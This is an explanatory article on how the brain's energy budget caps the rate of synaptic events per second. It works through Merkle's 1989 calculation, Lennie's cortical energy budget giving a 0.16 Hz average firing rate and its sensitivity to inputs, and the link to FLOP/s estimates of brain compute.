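# How the Brain's Energy Budget Limits Its Synaptic Operations per Second

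## What the calculation does and what it needs

The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight and, as Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* reports, takes about 20 percent of its energy. That comes to roughly 20 watts. Brain cells spend part of this power on sending signals to one another, and every signal costs something, so the brain can sustain only so many signals per second. One division gives the limit:

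events per second ≤ power available ÷ energy per event

A watt is one joule per second, so dividing the available power in watts by the joules each event uses gives the maximum number of events per second. In a made-up example, a brain has 10 watts available for events that use 10 femtojoules (10^-14 joules) each. It can support at most 10 ÷ 10^-14 = 10^15 events per second. Doubling the energy per event would halve this limit, and using half the power for something else would halve it again.

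This limit is the energy ceiling, the highest event rate that a given amount of power can sustain. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle worked out an early version in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (Merkle, 1989). Later figures for the brain's energy use put the ceiling at roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic events per second, so the made-up numbers are not far from the real ones. Nearly all the work is in finding the two inputs. The first is the energy per event, which requires defining an event and counting all the energy the brain uses because of it. The second is how much of the 20 watts is available for such events.

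### Where the energy goes when a neuron fires

A neuron is a cell that specialises in electrical and chemical signalling. It receives signals mostly through branching extensions called dendrites and sends them down a long, thin fibre called the axon. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 60 millivolts below the outside and has a much lower concentration of sodium. Pumps in the cell's membrane maintain this imbalance. When the voltage across the membrane reaches a threshold, channels open, sodium ions flow in, and the voltage briefly jumps. This pulse, called a spike or action potential, travels down the axon into all its branches.

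The branches end at synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. One spike reaching one synapse is a spike arrival. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the funder then named Open Philanthropy, calls this a "spike through synapse". A single spike produces thousands of arrivals because one axon connects to other neurons at thousands of synapses. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, uses a figure of 17,500 synapses for the average neuron in human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

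When a spike arrives at a synapse, calcium enters the end of the axon and may trigger a release, in which the synapse empties a small packet of transmitter chemical into the gap. The transmitter then opens channels in the receiving neuron. Arrivals often fail to trigger a release. Lennie assumed that half succeed, while Quanta Magazine puts the success rate at only 20 percent. By these figures, there are two to five times as many arrivals as releases, so a rate given in "synaptic events" is ambiguous by that factor unless the source specifies which is being counted. Unless stated otherwise, "synaptic event" here means a spike arrival, whether or not it triggers a release.

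Cells power all this with ATP, the molecule they use as fuel. Ions flow in through open channels without using ATP, because they move down their electrochemical gradients, but pumps need ATP to push them back out. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) says that pumps use one ATP for every three sodium ions expelled and one for every calcium ion. Counting the ions that a signal lets in is therefore enough to work out most of the energy it uses.

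The ATP needed for the spike itself depends on the area of membrane. A membrane stores charge as a capacitor does, with a capacitance of about 1 microfarad per square centimetre, or 10^-14 farads per square micrometre. Raising the voltage across one square micrometre by 0.1 volts takes 10^-15 coulombs, which is about 6,000 sodium ions, and expelling them uses about 2,000 ATP. Lennie's average cortical neuron has 100 millimetres of axon within the cortex. At a diameter of 0.3 micrometres, the axon has a surface of about 94,000 square micrometres (π × 0.3 × 100,000), so one spike uses at least 2 × 10^8 ATP, excluding activity at synapses. Real spikes admit more sodium than this minimum, and older and newer energy budgets differ on how much more.

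At the synapse, the sending neuron uses ATP to expel calcium and to retrieve and refill the packets of transmitter. Neighbouring support cells, the glia, use more to take up the released transmitter and convert it for reuse. The receiving neuron has to pump out the sodium and calcium that came in through its open channels, and in the cortical energy budgets of both Lennie and Howarth and colleagues, this is the largest energy use that signalling adds. Most of this energy is not needed when an arriving spike fails to cause release. The average energy used per arriving spike therefore depends on how often synapses fail, which is one reason the failure rate matters so much to the final figure.

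Neurons also use energy when they are not firing. Sodium leaks in at rest, and pumps must keep expelling it. Cells also replace their proteins and move materials along their axons. Estimates for this upkeep alone, excluding the energy that maintains the resting voltage, range from 25 percent of energy use in rodent grey matter (the tissue that holds most of the synapses) to 50 percent in the whole brain, according to Howarth and colleagues. Subtracting all of this fixed energy use from the total leaves the spike-dependent power, the only part available for synaptic events.

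Jamadar (2025), a review of brain imaging measurements, estimates that the brain uses only about 5 percent more energy during effortful, goal-directed tasks than at rest. The calculation can therefore use the same power figure for a resting brain and a busy one.

### From glucose watts to ATP joules

The familiar 20 watts is the energy in the glucose that the brain consumes, which a reader can check against measured fuel use. Basic Neurochemistry's *Substrates of Cerebral Metabolism* (1999) gives a glucose consumption of 31 micromoles per 100 grams of brain per minute. The same amount of tissue uses 156 micromoles of oxygen per minute, enough to burn only 26 micromoles of glucose completely, because each glucose molecule requires six oxygen molecules. Complete burning frees about 2,910 kilojoules per mole of glucose under the conditions inside cells, according to *The Oxidation of Glucose*,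 a page from eQuilibrator, an online calculator for biochemical energies. For a 1,400-gram brain, that comes to 17.7 watts at the 26-micromole rate and 21.0 watts at the 31-micromole rate.

Neurons cannot spend glucose directly, though. They turn it into ATP first, and about half the energy goes missing on the way. Starting from 20 watts:

1. 20 joules per second ÷ 2,910,000 joules per mole = 6.9 × 10^-6 moles of glucose per second.
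2. At 30 ATP per glucose, that makes 2.1 × 10^-4 moles of ATP per second, or about 1.2 × 10^20 molecules.
3. At 50,000 joules per mole of ATP, those molecules deliver about 10 watts.

Lennie assumes a yield of 30 ATP per glucose molecule, and other sources use similar figures. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) uses 31. The review *Synapses* counts 2 ATP from the first stage of glucose breakdown, 2 from the next and about 28 from the final stage, which uses oxygen, for a total of 32. eQuilibrator calculates that the energy in one glucose molecule could in principle produce about 65 ATP, but most organisms make 30 or fewer.

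The energy per ATP is a little less certain, because it depends on concentrations inside the cell. *Cytoskeletal Signaling* gives 12 kilocalories (50 kilojoules) per mole, or 8 × 10^-20 joules per molecule. eQuilibrator's figure of 65 implies about 45 kilojoules per mole (2,910 ÷ 65), which would give the brain 9 watts of ATP instead of 10.

Cells sometimes break down glucose without using oxygen even when oxygen is plentiful. According to Theriault (2023), this reduces the ATP yield 15-fold, which would leave about 2 ATP per glucose. Oxygen use accounts for 26 of the 31 micromoles of glucose the brain uses per 100 grams per minute. If the other 5 were all broken down without oxygen, the brain would make 26 × 30 + 5 × 2 = 790 micromoles of ATP per 100 grams per minute, instead of 31 × 30 = 930. The loss is therefore at most roughly 15 percent, which is small compared with the other uncertainties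 in the calculation.

Confusing glucose energy with ATP energy, which differ by a factor of two, is a much easier mistake to make. Estimates of energy per event nearly always start as counts of ATP, because they come from counting ions. Suppose an event uses 120,000 ATP, or 10 femtojoules. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by 10 femtojoules gives 2 × 10^15 events per second, but this is twice the correct rate, because the 20 watts is glucose energy and the 10 femtojoules is ATP energy. Dividing the 10 watts available as ATP by 10 femtojoules gives the correct rate of 10^15. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, guard against the mistake by stating whether a watt is a watt of glucose or of ATP. Lennie avoids it by dividing molecules by molecules instead of using joules. In the example, 1.2 × 10^20 ATP per second divided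 by 1.2 × 10^5 ATP per event also gives 10^15 events per second.

### A ceiling and an estimate

The ceiling is the highest rate of synaptic events that the available power could support, and the actual rate may be lower. Overestimating the power, or leaving out part of the energy an event uses, makes the ceiling too high, but it is still a valid, though loose, upper limit. Underestimating the power or overestimating the energy per event can put the ceiling below the brain's actual rate, which makes it false. A cautious calculation therefore errs towards a high estimate of the power and a low estimate of the energy per event.

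The same division also estimates the actual rate of events if the fixed energy use has been subtracted correctly and the energy per event includes everything the event requires. The brain uses its whole budget, so the remaining power must have gone to the events that took place, and dividing it by the energy per event gives their average rate. The reliability of this estimate depends mainly on how accurately the fixed energy use is known. If 8 of the 10 ATP watts are fixed, 2 watts remain for events, but if the true figure is 9, only 1 watt remains and the actual rate is half the estimate.

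### Why go through energy at all

A more obvious method is to multiply the number of synapses by the average firing rate. Merkle quotes a version in which 10^15 synapses at 10 impulses per second give 10^16 synaptic operations per second.

The firing rate is hard to determine because the calculation requires an average over all neurons, including silent ones, and nobody can record from all of them. Carlsmith notes that electrodes and similar techniques reach a limited number of neurons at a time. Scanning methods that cover the whole brain are far too coarse to detect individual spikes. Lennie argues that most studies also substantially over-represent active cells, because an experimenter lowering an electrode finds the cells that are firing. If so, averages from recordings will tend to be too high. Using the average of 4 spikes per second given by Quanta Magazine would alone cut Merkle's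 figure from 10^16 to 4 × 10^15.

Fuel use has no such sampling problem, because blood supplies silent neurons as well as active ones. It is also sensitive to firing rate. Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, calculated that one extra spike per neuron per second in rodent cortex would raise oxygen consumption by 145 millilitres per 100 grams per hour. At 22.4 litres per mole of gas, that is about 108 micromoles per 100 grams per minute. The human brain as a whole consumes 156 micromoles per 100 grams per minute. The comparison is crude, because neurons are packed differently in rodent grey matter than in a human brain, but it suggests that an error of several spikes per second in the average rate would imply oxygen consumption clearly at odds with the measured value.

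The energy method also has unknowns. Measuring ATP directly in a living human brain is highly invasive, so researchers infer it from glucose and blood flow. Estimates of the energy each event uses rely largely on ion counts from rodents. These unknowns differ from those in the recordings, so the energy method is useful as a check.

### From events to FLOP/s

Much of the interest in such a check comes from people who compare brains with computers. They usually measure computation in FLOPs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation (addition, subtraction, multiplication or division) on two floating-point numbers, which a computer stores as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

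A mechanistic estimate of brain compute counts biological events or parts and assigns a number of operations to each. Carlsmith describes the aim as finding the FLOP/s that a computer would need to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform the same tasks. The simplest version multiplies three numbers: synapses, spikes per second, and FLOPs per spike arrival. The first two give an event rate, which cannot exceed what the brain's energy supply can support. The third is a judgement about how much arithmetic it takes to imitate what a spike arrival does, and measuring the brain's energy use cannot determine it.

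Carlsmith also discusses a separate use of the energy budget, the "limit method", which relies on Landauer's principle that erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat at body temperature. Twenty watts would allow nearly 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. The synaptic ceiling is millions of times lower because it is based on the energy neurons actually use per event, which is far more than the physical minimum.

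The calculation starts by defining the event, because the energy per event is undefined without it. The next steps are to estimate the power left over for spikes, find the average firing rate that power can support, and convert the rate by division into synaptic events per second. The result is then tested against newer energy budgets and recorded firing rates. After that, the ceiling can be used to check published estimates of brain compute. The last and most disputed step is the conversion to FLOP/s.

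## Choosing what counts as one event

By Lennie's figures, a spike in human cortex travels along about 100 millimetres of axon, arrives at 17,500 synapses and, if half of them fail, causes 8,750 releases. A calculation could count each millimetre of axon travelled, each spike, each arrival at a synapse or each release as one event. Depending on the choice, the same brain activity gives rates that differ by a factor of up to 17,500.

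Merkle based his energy calculation on distance. He argued that moving signals between computer gates becomes a major limit as the gates get faster and cheaper, and that the brain likewise could not compute unless impulses carried information between synapses. Modern hardware supports his point about moving signals. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory takes about 64,000 times as much. But a signal in an axon doesn't affect another neuron until it reaches a synapse, and the energy used per millimetre varies enormously between axons.

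Whole spikes are easier to observe because electrodes record them directly, but they represent very different amounts of work. According to Howarth and colleagues, a granule cell in the cerebellum receives about 4 excitatory inputs, while a Purkinje cell receives about 26,000 active ones. Counting spikes treats each output from either cell as one event.

The case for counting releases is that an arriving spike has little effect on the receiving neuron unless the synapse releases transmitter. How often synapses fail to do so, on average, is not well known. Estimates range from 80 percent, in Quanta Magazine, to under 20 percent, in recordings of infrequent spikes cited in the supplement to Lennie's paper. *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy-efficient synapses* explains that a single connection can have several packets of transmitter ready for release, so it is also unclear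 what counts as one release.

Failures may also help synapses work efficiently. Theoretical analyses cited in *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* explain the low release probability of cortical synapses as a way to maximise the information sent per unit of energy. A simulation that copied this behaviour would have to process every arriving spike to determine whether it triggers release.

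Counting spike arrivals avoids most of these problems. It requires no failure rate, and mechanistic estimates such as Carlsmith's are given in FLOPs per spike arrival, so spike arrivals are the most useful unit for a calculation that ends in FLOP/s.

### Merkle's energy per millimetre

Merkle started with 25 watts for the whole brain and rounded it down to 10, because a significant fraction does not go to useful computation. He then worked out the energy an impulse uses in a myelinated axon, which has a fatty insulating sheath called myelin. Gaps called nodes of Ranvier interrupt the sheath about once per millimetre, and the impulse jumps from one node to the next. Myelin lowers the capacitance of the membrane, so less sodium has to enter, as *The node of Ranvier in CNS pathology* explains. Merkle's calculation runs as follows:

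1. A small node has 30 square micrometres of membrane. At 10^-14 farads per square micrometre, its capacitance is 3 × 10^-13 farads.
2. The myelinated stretch to the next node is 500 times as long as the node, but has 250 times less capacitance per unit area. It therefore adds twice the node's capacitance, for a total of 9 × 10^-13 farads.
3. The difference in sodium concentration acts like roughly 50 millivolts on top of the resting 60. The total is 0.11 volts.
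4. A capacitor stores ½ × capacitance × voltage². Here that is ½ × 9 × 10^-13 × 0.11² = 5.4 × 10^-15 joules, which Merkle rounds to 5 × 10^-15.
5. Ten watts ÷ 5 × 10^-15 joules = 2 × 10^15 one-millimetre jumps per second.

Merkle meant this as an upper limit. He chose a small node because larger fibres and unmyelinated ones use more energy. He thought the result was unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

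To convert jumps into synaptic operations, he needed the average distance between synapses, which neuroscience textbooks did not usually give. He inferred it from the speed of vision. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, and each synapse delays the signal by about 1 millisecond, so the signal can pass through at most 100 synapses in a row. In that time it probably travels about 100 millimetres, from the eye to the back of the brain and a little further. That gives one synapse per millimetre, so 2 × 10^15 jumps per second correspond to 2 × 10^15 synaptic operations per second.

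Merkle's overall estimate was 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second. This range also draws on his count of 10^16 from synapses and firing rates, and on a figure of 10^12 to 10^14 that he scaled up from the retina. The range mixes units, because the retinal figure counts analog additions, which Merkle considered more powerful than synaptic operations.

On a cryonics mailing list, Thomas Donaldson suspected he could find reasons to doubt the estimate by as much as a factor of 10, but he called this trivial compared with the question of what the number signified. Merkle (1989), in *Re: Brain Computational Memory Limits*, answered that it mainly signified that future hardware would outperform the brain by a very large margin. A factor of 10 hardly affects that argument, but it matters a great deal to anyone using the ceiling to check other estimates.

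### The energy needed to pump out sodium

Merkle's 5 × 10^-15 joules is the energy stored in the membrane's charge. The cell restores that charge by pumping out sodium, at one ATP for every three ions, and this takes more energy than the capacitor formula gives. For one of Merkle's jumps:

- The charge is 9 × 10^-13 farads × 0.11 volts = 9.9 × 10^-14 coulombs.
- Each sodium ion carries 1.6 × 10^-19 coulombs, so about 620,000 ions enter.
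- Pumping them out takes about 206,000 ATP.
- At 8 × 10^-20 joules per ATP, that is 1.65 × 10^-14 joules, about three times Merkle's figure.

The capacitance cancels out of this comparison, so the factor of three applies to any axon at the same voltage. Expelling one ion uses a third of an ATP, or 2.7 × 10^-20 joules. The energy per ion in the capacitor formula is only half of 0.11 volts × 1.6 × 10^-19 coulombs, or 0.9 × 10^-20 joules. Much of the difference goes into driving currents through the membrane. In a standard mathematical model of the spike, ion channels consume about 76 percent of the energy that ATP supplies, according to *Neural Energy Supply-Consumption Properties Based on Hodgkin-Huxley Model*.

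With the pumping included, 10 watts can support about 6 × 10^14 millimetres per second (10 ÷ 1.65 × 10^-14). Merkle's 10 watts matches the power the brain gets as ATP, so the units are consistent. The calculation leaves no power for fixed energy use, which is acceptable in an upper limit.

### How many synapses a millimetre of axon carries

A larger problem with Merkle's spacing of one synapse per millimetre is that the visual argument estimates how many synapses a signal crosses in series along one path through the brain, but a spike reaches all the synapses on its axon. Lennie's figures of 17,500 synapses on 100 millimetres of axon give 175 per millimetre. The density in mouse cortex is similar. According to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*, one cubic millimetre contains 4 kilometres of axon and more than 524 million synapses, or about 130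 per millimetre of axon.

At 175 synapses per millimetre, Merkle's 2 × 10^15 jumps per second correspond to 3.5 × 10^17 arrivals at synapses per second. Including the energy for pumping lowers the jumps to 6 × 10^14 per second and the arrivals to just over 10^17. That is still ten times his own count from synapses and firing rates, so this upper limit is too high to be very useful.

It is this high because the calculation includes only the energy of moving the spike along the axon, which is 206,000 ÷ 175, or about 1,200 ATP, per arrival. On Lennie's figures, activity at synapses uses about 1.4 × 10^9 ATP per spike, or 80,000 per arrival. That is nearly 70 times as much, so the energy per arrival has to include it.

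Merkle's energy per millimetre is also far too low for most axons in the cortex. Lennie treats them as unmyelinated and estimates that 33 percent of the 2.4 × 10^9 ATP used per spike goes to carrying it along the axon. That is about 8 × 10^6 ATP per millimetre, or 6.4 × 10^-13 joules, more than 100 times Merkle's figure. At that rate, ten watts would carry spikes along 1.6 × 10^13 millimetres of axon per second. With 175 synapses per millimetre, that gives about 2.7 × 10^15 arrivals per second, and including the energy used at the synapses would lower this number.

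This figure is very close to Merkle's original 2 × 10^15, but only because two large errors nearly cancel. He underestimated synapse density by a factor of 175 and the energy used per millimetre of cortical axon by a factor of more than 100.

Myelin may not save much energy inside the cortex. Lennie's supplement describes a simulation by M. Häusser and A. Roth in which a spike in 100 millimetres of myelinated cortical axon lets in 1.8 × 10^9 sodium ions, 76 percent as many as in an unmyelinated one. That works out at 6 × 10^6 ATP per millimetre, about 30 times the 206,000 ATP from Merkle's geometry. Merkle had little to check his figure against. Even in 2011, Neishabouri and Faisal remarked in *The metabolic efficiency of myelinated vs unmyelinated axons* that nobody had directly estimated the energy a spike uses in myelinated nerve fibres.

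Lennie's figures leave out the myelinated stretches of axon that run through white matter, the tissue that connects distant parts of the brain. This probably matters little, because carrying spikes takes less than 1 percent of white matter's energy, according to *Axonal energy metabolism, and the effects in aging and neurodegenerative diseases*.

### Including everything the event triggers

The energy per event must include all the energy that the brain uses because of the event, in any cell, and none that it would have used anyway. For a spike arriving at a synapse, this means a share of the energy used to produce the spike and carry it down the axon, plus the energy that the sending neuron, the receiving neuron and the glia use at the synapse as a result. It excludes fixed energy use, such as the energy that myelin-producing cells need to maintain their resting voltage.

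Leaving out part of an event's energy use can change the answer considerably. In a worked example in *Shared input and recurrency in neural networks for metabolically efficient information transmission*, a spike uses 1.25 × 10^8 ATP in a neuron's cell body, but 5 × 10^8 once the axon is included. For rodents, BioNumbers' *ATP usage on signaling in rodents* gives 3.84 × 10^8 ATP for the spike itself and another 3.28 × 10^8 for signalling by glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, so leaving out glutamate signalling would nearly halve the total.

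An incomplete count can reverse a conclusion. Lu and colleagues found that synapses with a high release probability use energy more efficiently, which seems to contradict the theory that low probabilities are efficient. But they counted only the energy used by the sending neuron, as *Effects of Metabolic Energy on Synaptic Transmission and Dendritic Integration* points out, and the receiving neuron uses far more.

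*Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* suggests that earlier budgets underestimated the energy synapses need to retrieve used packets of transmitter, because retrieval quickly becomes much worse when researchers block ATP production. If so, ceilings based on those budgets are somewhat too high.

The simplest way to apply the rule is to add up everything a spike triggers and divide by the number of arrivals. The energy that a receiving neuron uses to pump out ions belongs to the spike that opened its channels. If the receiving neuron then fires, its spike starts a new total, and no energy is counted twice. The same method works for each of the other events. Using Lennie's 2.4 × 10^9 ATP per spike and 8 × 10^-20 joules per ATP:

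| Event | Number per spike | ATP per event | Joules per event |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole spike | 1 | 2.4 × 10^9 | 1.9 × 10^-10 |
| Millimetre of axon | 100 | 2.4 × 10^7 | 1.9 × 10^-12 |
| Release | 8,750 | 2.7 × 10^5 | 2.2 × 10^-14 |
| Spike arrival | 17,500 | 1.4 × 10^5 | 1.1 × 10^-14 |

All four rows describe the same activity, so once the energy is complete, choosing an event is only a choice of unit.

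A calculation of synaptic operations per second can easily leave out part of the energy each operation uses. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) describes an energy budget by Karlheinz Meier that counts two kinds of event, spikes and synaptic transmissions. In this budget, 10^11 neurons each fire once per second at 10^-10 joules per spike, which takes 10 watts. Transmission at 10^15 synapses, also once per second, takes another 10 watts at 10^-14 joules each. Dividing the full 20 watts by 10^-14 joules would give 2 × 10^15 transmissions per second, twice Meier's number, because it ignores the power used by spikes. With 10,000 synapses per neuron, each transmission's share of a spike is 10^-10 ÷ 10^4 = 10^-14 joules. Including that share raises the energy per transmission to 2 × 10^-14 joules, so 20 watts supports 10^15 transmissions per second.

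The failure rate still affects the energy per arrival. In Lennie's budget, 61 percent of a spike's energy goes to releases and their effects. If 20 percent of arrivals triggered a release instead of 50 percent, that part would fall to 24 percent of the original total, and the whole spike would use about 1.5 × 10^9 ATP. Each arrival would then use about 86,000 ATP instead of 137,000, but each release would use about 430,000 instead of 274,000, because the energy of carrying the spike would be spread over fewer releases.

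## From cortical fuel use to an average firing rate

By Lennie's figures, each spike arriving at a synapse in the cortex uses about 1.4 × 10^5 ATP. To estimate how much ATP is available for spikes, he took the cortex's total fuel use and subtracted the energy it uses whether or not neurons fire. He then divided the remainder by the ATP per spike, which gave an average firing rate of 0.16 Hz, or about one spike per neuron every six seconds.

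Estimates of brain compute depend heavily on this number. Carlsmith, in his report for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gives metabolic estimates more weight than any other evidence about average firing rates, so an error in the 0.16 Hz figure would carry over into his compute estimates.

### The ATP left for spikes

Lennie's calculation of the available ATP has six steps:

1. The human cortex has a surface of 190,000 square millimetres and is 2.5 millimetres thick. That makes 475,000 cubic millimetres, or 475 grams at 1 gram per cubic centimetre.
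2. Scans of people at rest show that cortex uses about 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. For 475 grams, that is 190 micromoles per minute.
3. At 30 ATP per glucose, the cortex makes 5,700 micromoles of ATP per minute, or 3.4 × 10^21 molecules.
4. The sodium-potassium pump uses about half of this, 1.7 × 10^21 per minute.
5. Maintaining resting potentials, the voltages across the membranes of inactive cells, takes 1.3 × 10^21 of the pump's share.
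6. About 3.9 × 10^20 ATP per minute remain for the ion movements that spikes cause.

The sodium-potassium pump expels sodium in exchange for potassium. The estimate of its share of the ATP comes from experiments with ouabain, a drug that blocks the pump and lowers the brain's energy use by about 50 percent. Lennie assigns most of the other half to moving materials along axons and dendrites, chemical signalling inside cells and general upkeep.

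The figure for resting potentials comes from rodents. A typical rodent neuron needs 3.42 × 10^8 ATP per second to pump out the sodium that leaks in at rest, according to BioNumbers' *ATPs/s is needed to run the Na+/K+ pump*. Lennie assumes that the leak grows with the area of membrane, which is about 2.5 times larger in a human neuron, and arrives at 8.6 × 10^8 ATP per second. He gives each astrocyte, a common type of glial cell, 3.1 × 10^8. The totals per minute are:

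- Neurons: 8.6 × 10^8 × 1.9 × 10^10 cells × 60 seconds = 9.8 × 10^20 ATP.
- Glia: 3.1 × 10^8 × 1.8 × 10^10 cells × 60 seconds = 3.3 × 10^20 ATP.

At 8 × 10^-20 joules per ATP, the whole cortex uses about 4.5 watts from ATP. Of this, 2.3 watts go to functions other than the sodium-potassium pump and 1.7 watts to maintaining resting potentials. That leaves only about 0.5 watts for spike-dependent activity.

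The size of the cortex doesn't affect the estimated firing rate, because a larger cortex uses more glucose but also has more neurons, so volume cancels out. This helps because people's cortical surface areas vary from about 160,000 to 250,000 square millimetres, and one older measurement of a single brain found about twice the volume that Lennie uses. Volume does affect totals for the whole cortex, such as the number of spikes per second.

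### The ATP used by one spike

A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about 7 × 10^8 synapses and 40,000 neurons, which is where the figure of 17,500 synapses per neuron comes from. Lennie adds up the ATP used by a spike and its 8,750 releases in three parts:

| Part of the energy use | Calculation | ATP per spike | Included in the pump's budget? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Currents in the receiving neurons | 8,750 releases × about 140,000 | 1.2 × 10^9 | Yes |
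| Carrying the spike through the axon and dendrites | Rodent figure × about 2.5 | 9.2 × 10^8 | Yes |
| Releasing and recycling transmitter | 8,750 releases × about 23,000 | 2.1 × 10^8 | No |
| Total | | 2.4 × 10^9 | |

The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.

Lennie assumes that a single synapse works the same way in rats and humans when he estimates the energy used by currents in receiving neurons. For the energy used to carry the spike, he scales up a rodent estimate of 3.84 × 10^8 ATP. Multiplying this by 2.5 would give 9.6 × 10^8 ATP, but the true increase is slightly smaller because human cell bodies are no bigger than those of rats.

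During an action potential, sodium entering the cell and potassium leaving it partly cancel each other's effect on the voltage, so more sodium has to enter than the minimum needed to charge the membrane. The rodent estimate multiplies that minimum by four to account for this, according to the passage quoted in BioNumbers' *ATP molecules to be hydrolyzed to initiate the action potential*. *Energy-efficient action potentials in hippocampal mossy fibers* (2009) later found a factor of only 1.3 in one type of rat axon, and newer energy budgets use a lower factor as a result.

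### Why the division uses 2.2 × 10^9

The final division is:

- 3.9 × 10^20 ATP per minute ÷ 60 = 6.5 × 10^18 ATP per second.
- 6.5 × 10^18 ÷ 2.2 × 10^9 ATP per spike = 3.0 × 10^9 spikes per second.
- 3.0 × 10^9 ÷ 1.9 × 10^10 neurons = 0.16 spikes per neuron per second.

The second line uses 2.2 × 10^9 ATP per spike, although the total was 2.4 × 10^9. *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015), a review of the calculation by the research group AI Impacts, calls this an inconsistency that "appears to be an error, but a small one".

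The 3.9 × 10^20 ATP is what remains of the sodium-potassium pump's share, so the energy per spike should cover only the pump's work. Lennie therefore correctly subtracts the ATP used to release and recycle transmitter: 2.4 × 10^9 − 2.1 × 10^8 = 2.2 × 10^9. He describes the result as the ATP needed to reverse the sodium and potassium movements of one spike. His chart of the cortex's energy use also lists transmitter recycling and the calcium movements of release separately from the pump's work, at less than 1 percent each.

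The separation isn't perfect. Glia take up transmitter together with sodium, for example, and the sodium-potassium pump must then expel that sodium. Even attributing all 2.4 × 10^9 ATP to the pump would only lower the rate to 0.14 Hz. AI Impacts mixes the two versions in its main text. It uses 2.4 × 10^9 to get 2.7 × 10^9 spikes per second for the whole cortex, then gives the average as 0.16 Hz, although 2.7 × 10^9 ÷ 1.9 × 10^10 is 0.14.

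### A small difference between two large numbers

In a supplement to his paper, Lennie changed one input at a time and recalculated the rate:

| Change | Average firing rate (Hz) |
|---|---:|
| None | 0.16 |
| 20% of arrivals fail to cause release, instead of 50% | 0.12 |
| 80% of arrivals fail | 0.24 |
| Half as many neurons per cubic millimetre | 0.23 |
| Spikes in stellate cells, a less common type of neuron, use half as much energy | 0.17 |
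| All axons within the cortex have myelin | 0.18 |
| Axons and dendrites are 25% thicker but fill the same volume | 0.26 |
| Glucose use is 0.60 micromoles per gram per minute, instead of 0.40 | 0.51 |
| The pump uses 40% of ATP, instead of 50% | 0.02 |
| The pump uses 60% of ATP | 0.30 |

Changing the failure rate from 20 to 80 percent only doubles the firing rate, because failures don't affect the energy needed to carry the spike. Neuron density has a limited effect because most of the energy use depends on total membrane area and the number of synapses, and neither depends on how many cells share them.

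The pump's share has a much larger effect. Raising it from 40 to 60 percent increases the firing rate 15-fold, because the ATP for spikes is a small difference between two large numbers:

- At 40 percent, the pump gets 1.36 × 10^21 ATP per minute. Resting potentials take 1.3 × 10^21, which leaves only 0.06 × 10^21 for spikes.
- At 60 percent, it gets 2.04 × 10^21, which leaves 0.74 × 10^21.

Starting from Lennie's best estimate, a 1 percent increase in the pump's ATP raises the firing rate by 4.4 percent (1.7 ÷ 0.39), while a 1 percent increase in the ATP per spike lowers it by only 1 percent. The pump's ATP is the product of glucose use and the pump's share, so the same percentage change in either has the same effect on the firing rate. The highest rate in the table comes from a glucose use of 0.60, but that is the top of the published range, and Lennie considers the measurements of glucose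 use more consistent than those of the pump's share.

He concludes that no single source of uncertainty has a large effect on the sustainable rate. That is reasonable for judging whether neurons could average several spikes per second, but less convincing for the 0.16 Hz figure itself, which one plausible change can cut by a factor of eight.

The ATP used to maintain resting potentials affects the estimated rate nearly as much, but the supplement gives no alternative rates for it. If resting potentials took 20 percent less ATP, the rate would rise to 0.26 Hz, and if they took 20 percent more, it would fall to 0.05 Hz. At 30 percent more, no ATP would be left for spikes. Lennie says this input is less certain than the others. He assumed that the membrane resists leaks better than most experiments have found, so resting potentials may take more ATP than he allowed. But an electrode can damage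 the cell it enters and make the membrane look leakier than it is.

### How much ATP the pump really uses

Most other evidence puts the pump's share at 50 percent or more. BioNumbers' *Contribution of Na+K+ATPase to oxygen consumption rate of brain in standard state* gives 50 to 60 percent for rats. *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* (Engl, Jolivet and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier work in which about 45 percent of energy use in the living brain continued without the pump. That leaves about 55 percent for the pump, which would raise Lennie's rate to 0.23 Hz.

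Engl and colleagues also tested the pump's share directly. They lowered an oxygen sensor into hippocampal slices from ten-day-old rats before and after blocking the pump with ouabain. This halved the tissue's oxygen use in a solution without calcium, but they saw no such reduction when calcium was present.

The slices were almost silent, which weakens this result's support for Lennie's 50 percent. Blocking spikes and synaptic transmission made no detectable difference to oxygen levels, so nearly all of the pump's work must have gone to maintaining resting potentials. Neurons in an awake brain also fire, which should increase the pump's share. Tissue from such young animals may differ from adult cortex.

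The same experiments suggest which processes account for the fixed energy use outside the pump. Stopping the turnover of actin, a protein that forms part of the cell's internal skeleton, reduced oxygen use by 25 percent. Stopping the turnover of microtubules, another part of the skeleton, reduced it by 22 percent, and blocking the production of fats and proteins by 18 percent. Together with the pump's 50 percent, these reductions add up to 115 percent, so some of them must overlap or be too high.

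Lennie's 50 percent for upkeep matches the whole-brain estimate, but the share may be smaller in grey matter, which includes the cortex. Howarth and colleagues give a figure as low as 25 percent for grey matter in rodents. If upkeep also took only 25 percent in human cortex, the pump could use up to 75 percent of the ATP, or 2.55 × 10^21 molecules per minute. Resting potentials would use 1.3 × 10^21 of these, leaving 1.25 × 10^21 for spikes, enough for about 0.5 Hz. An error in the pump's share is therefore more likely to have made Lennie's estimate of the firing rate too low than too high.

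### How high the rate could go

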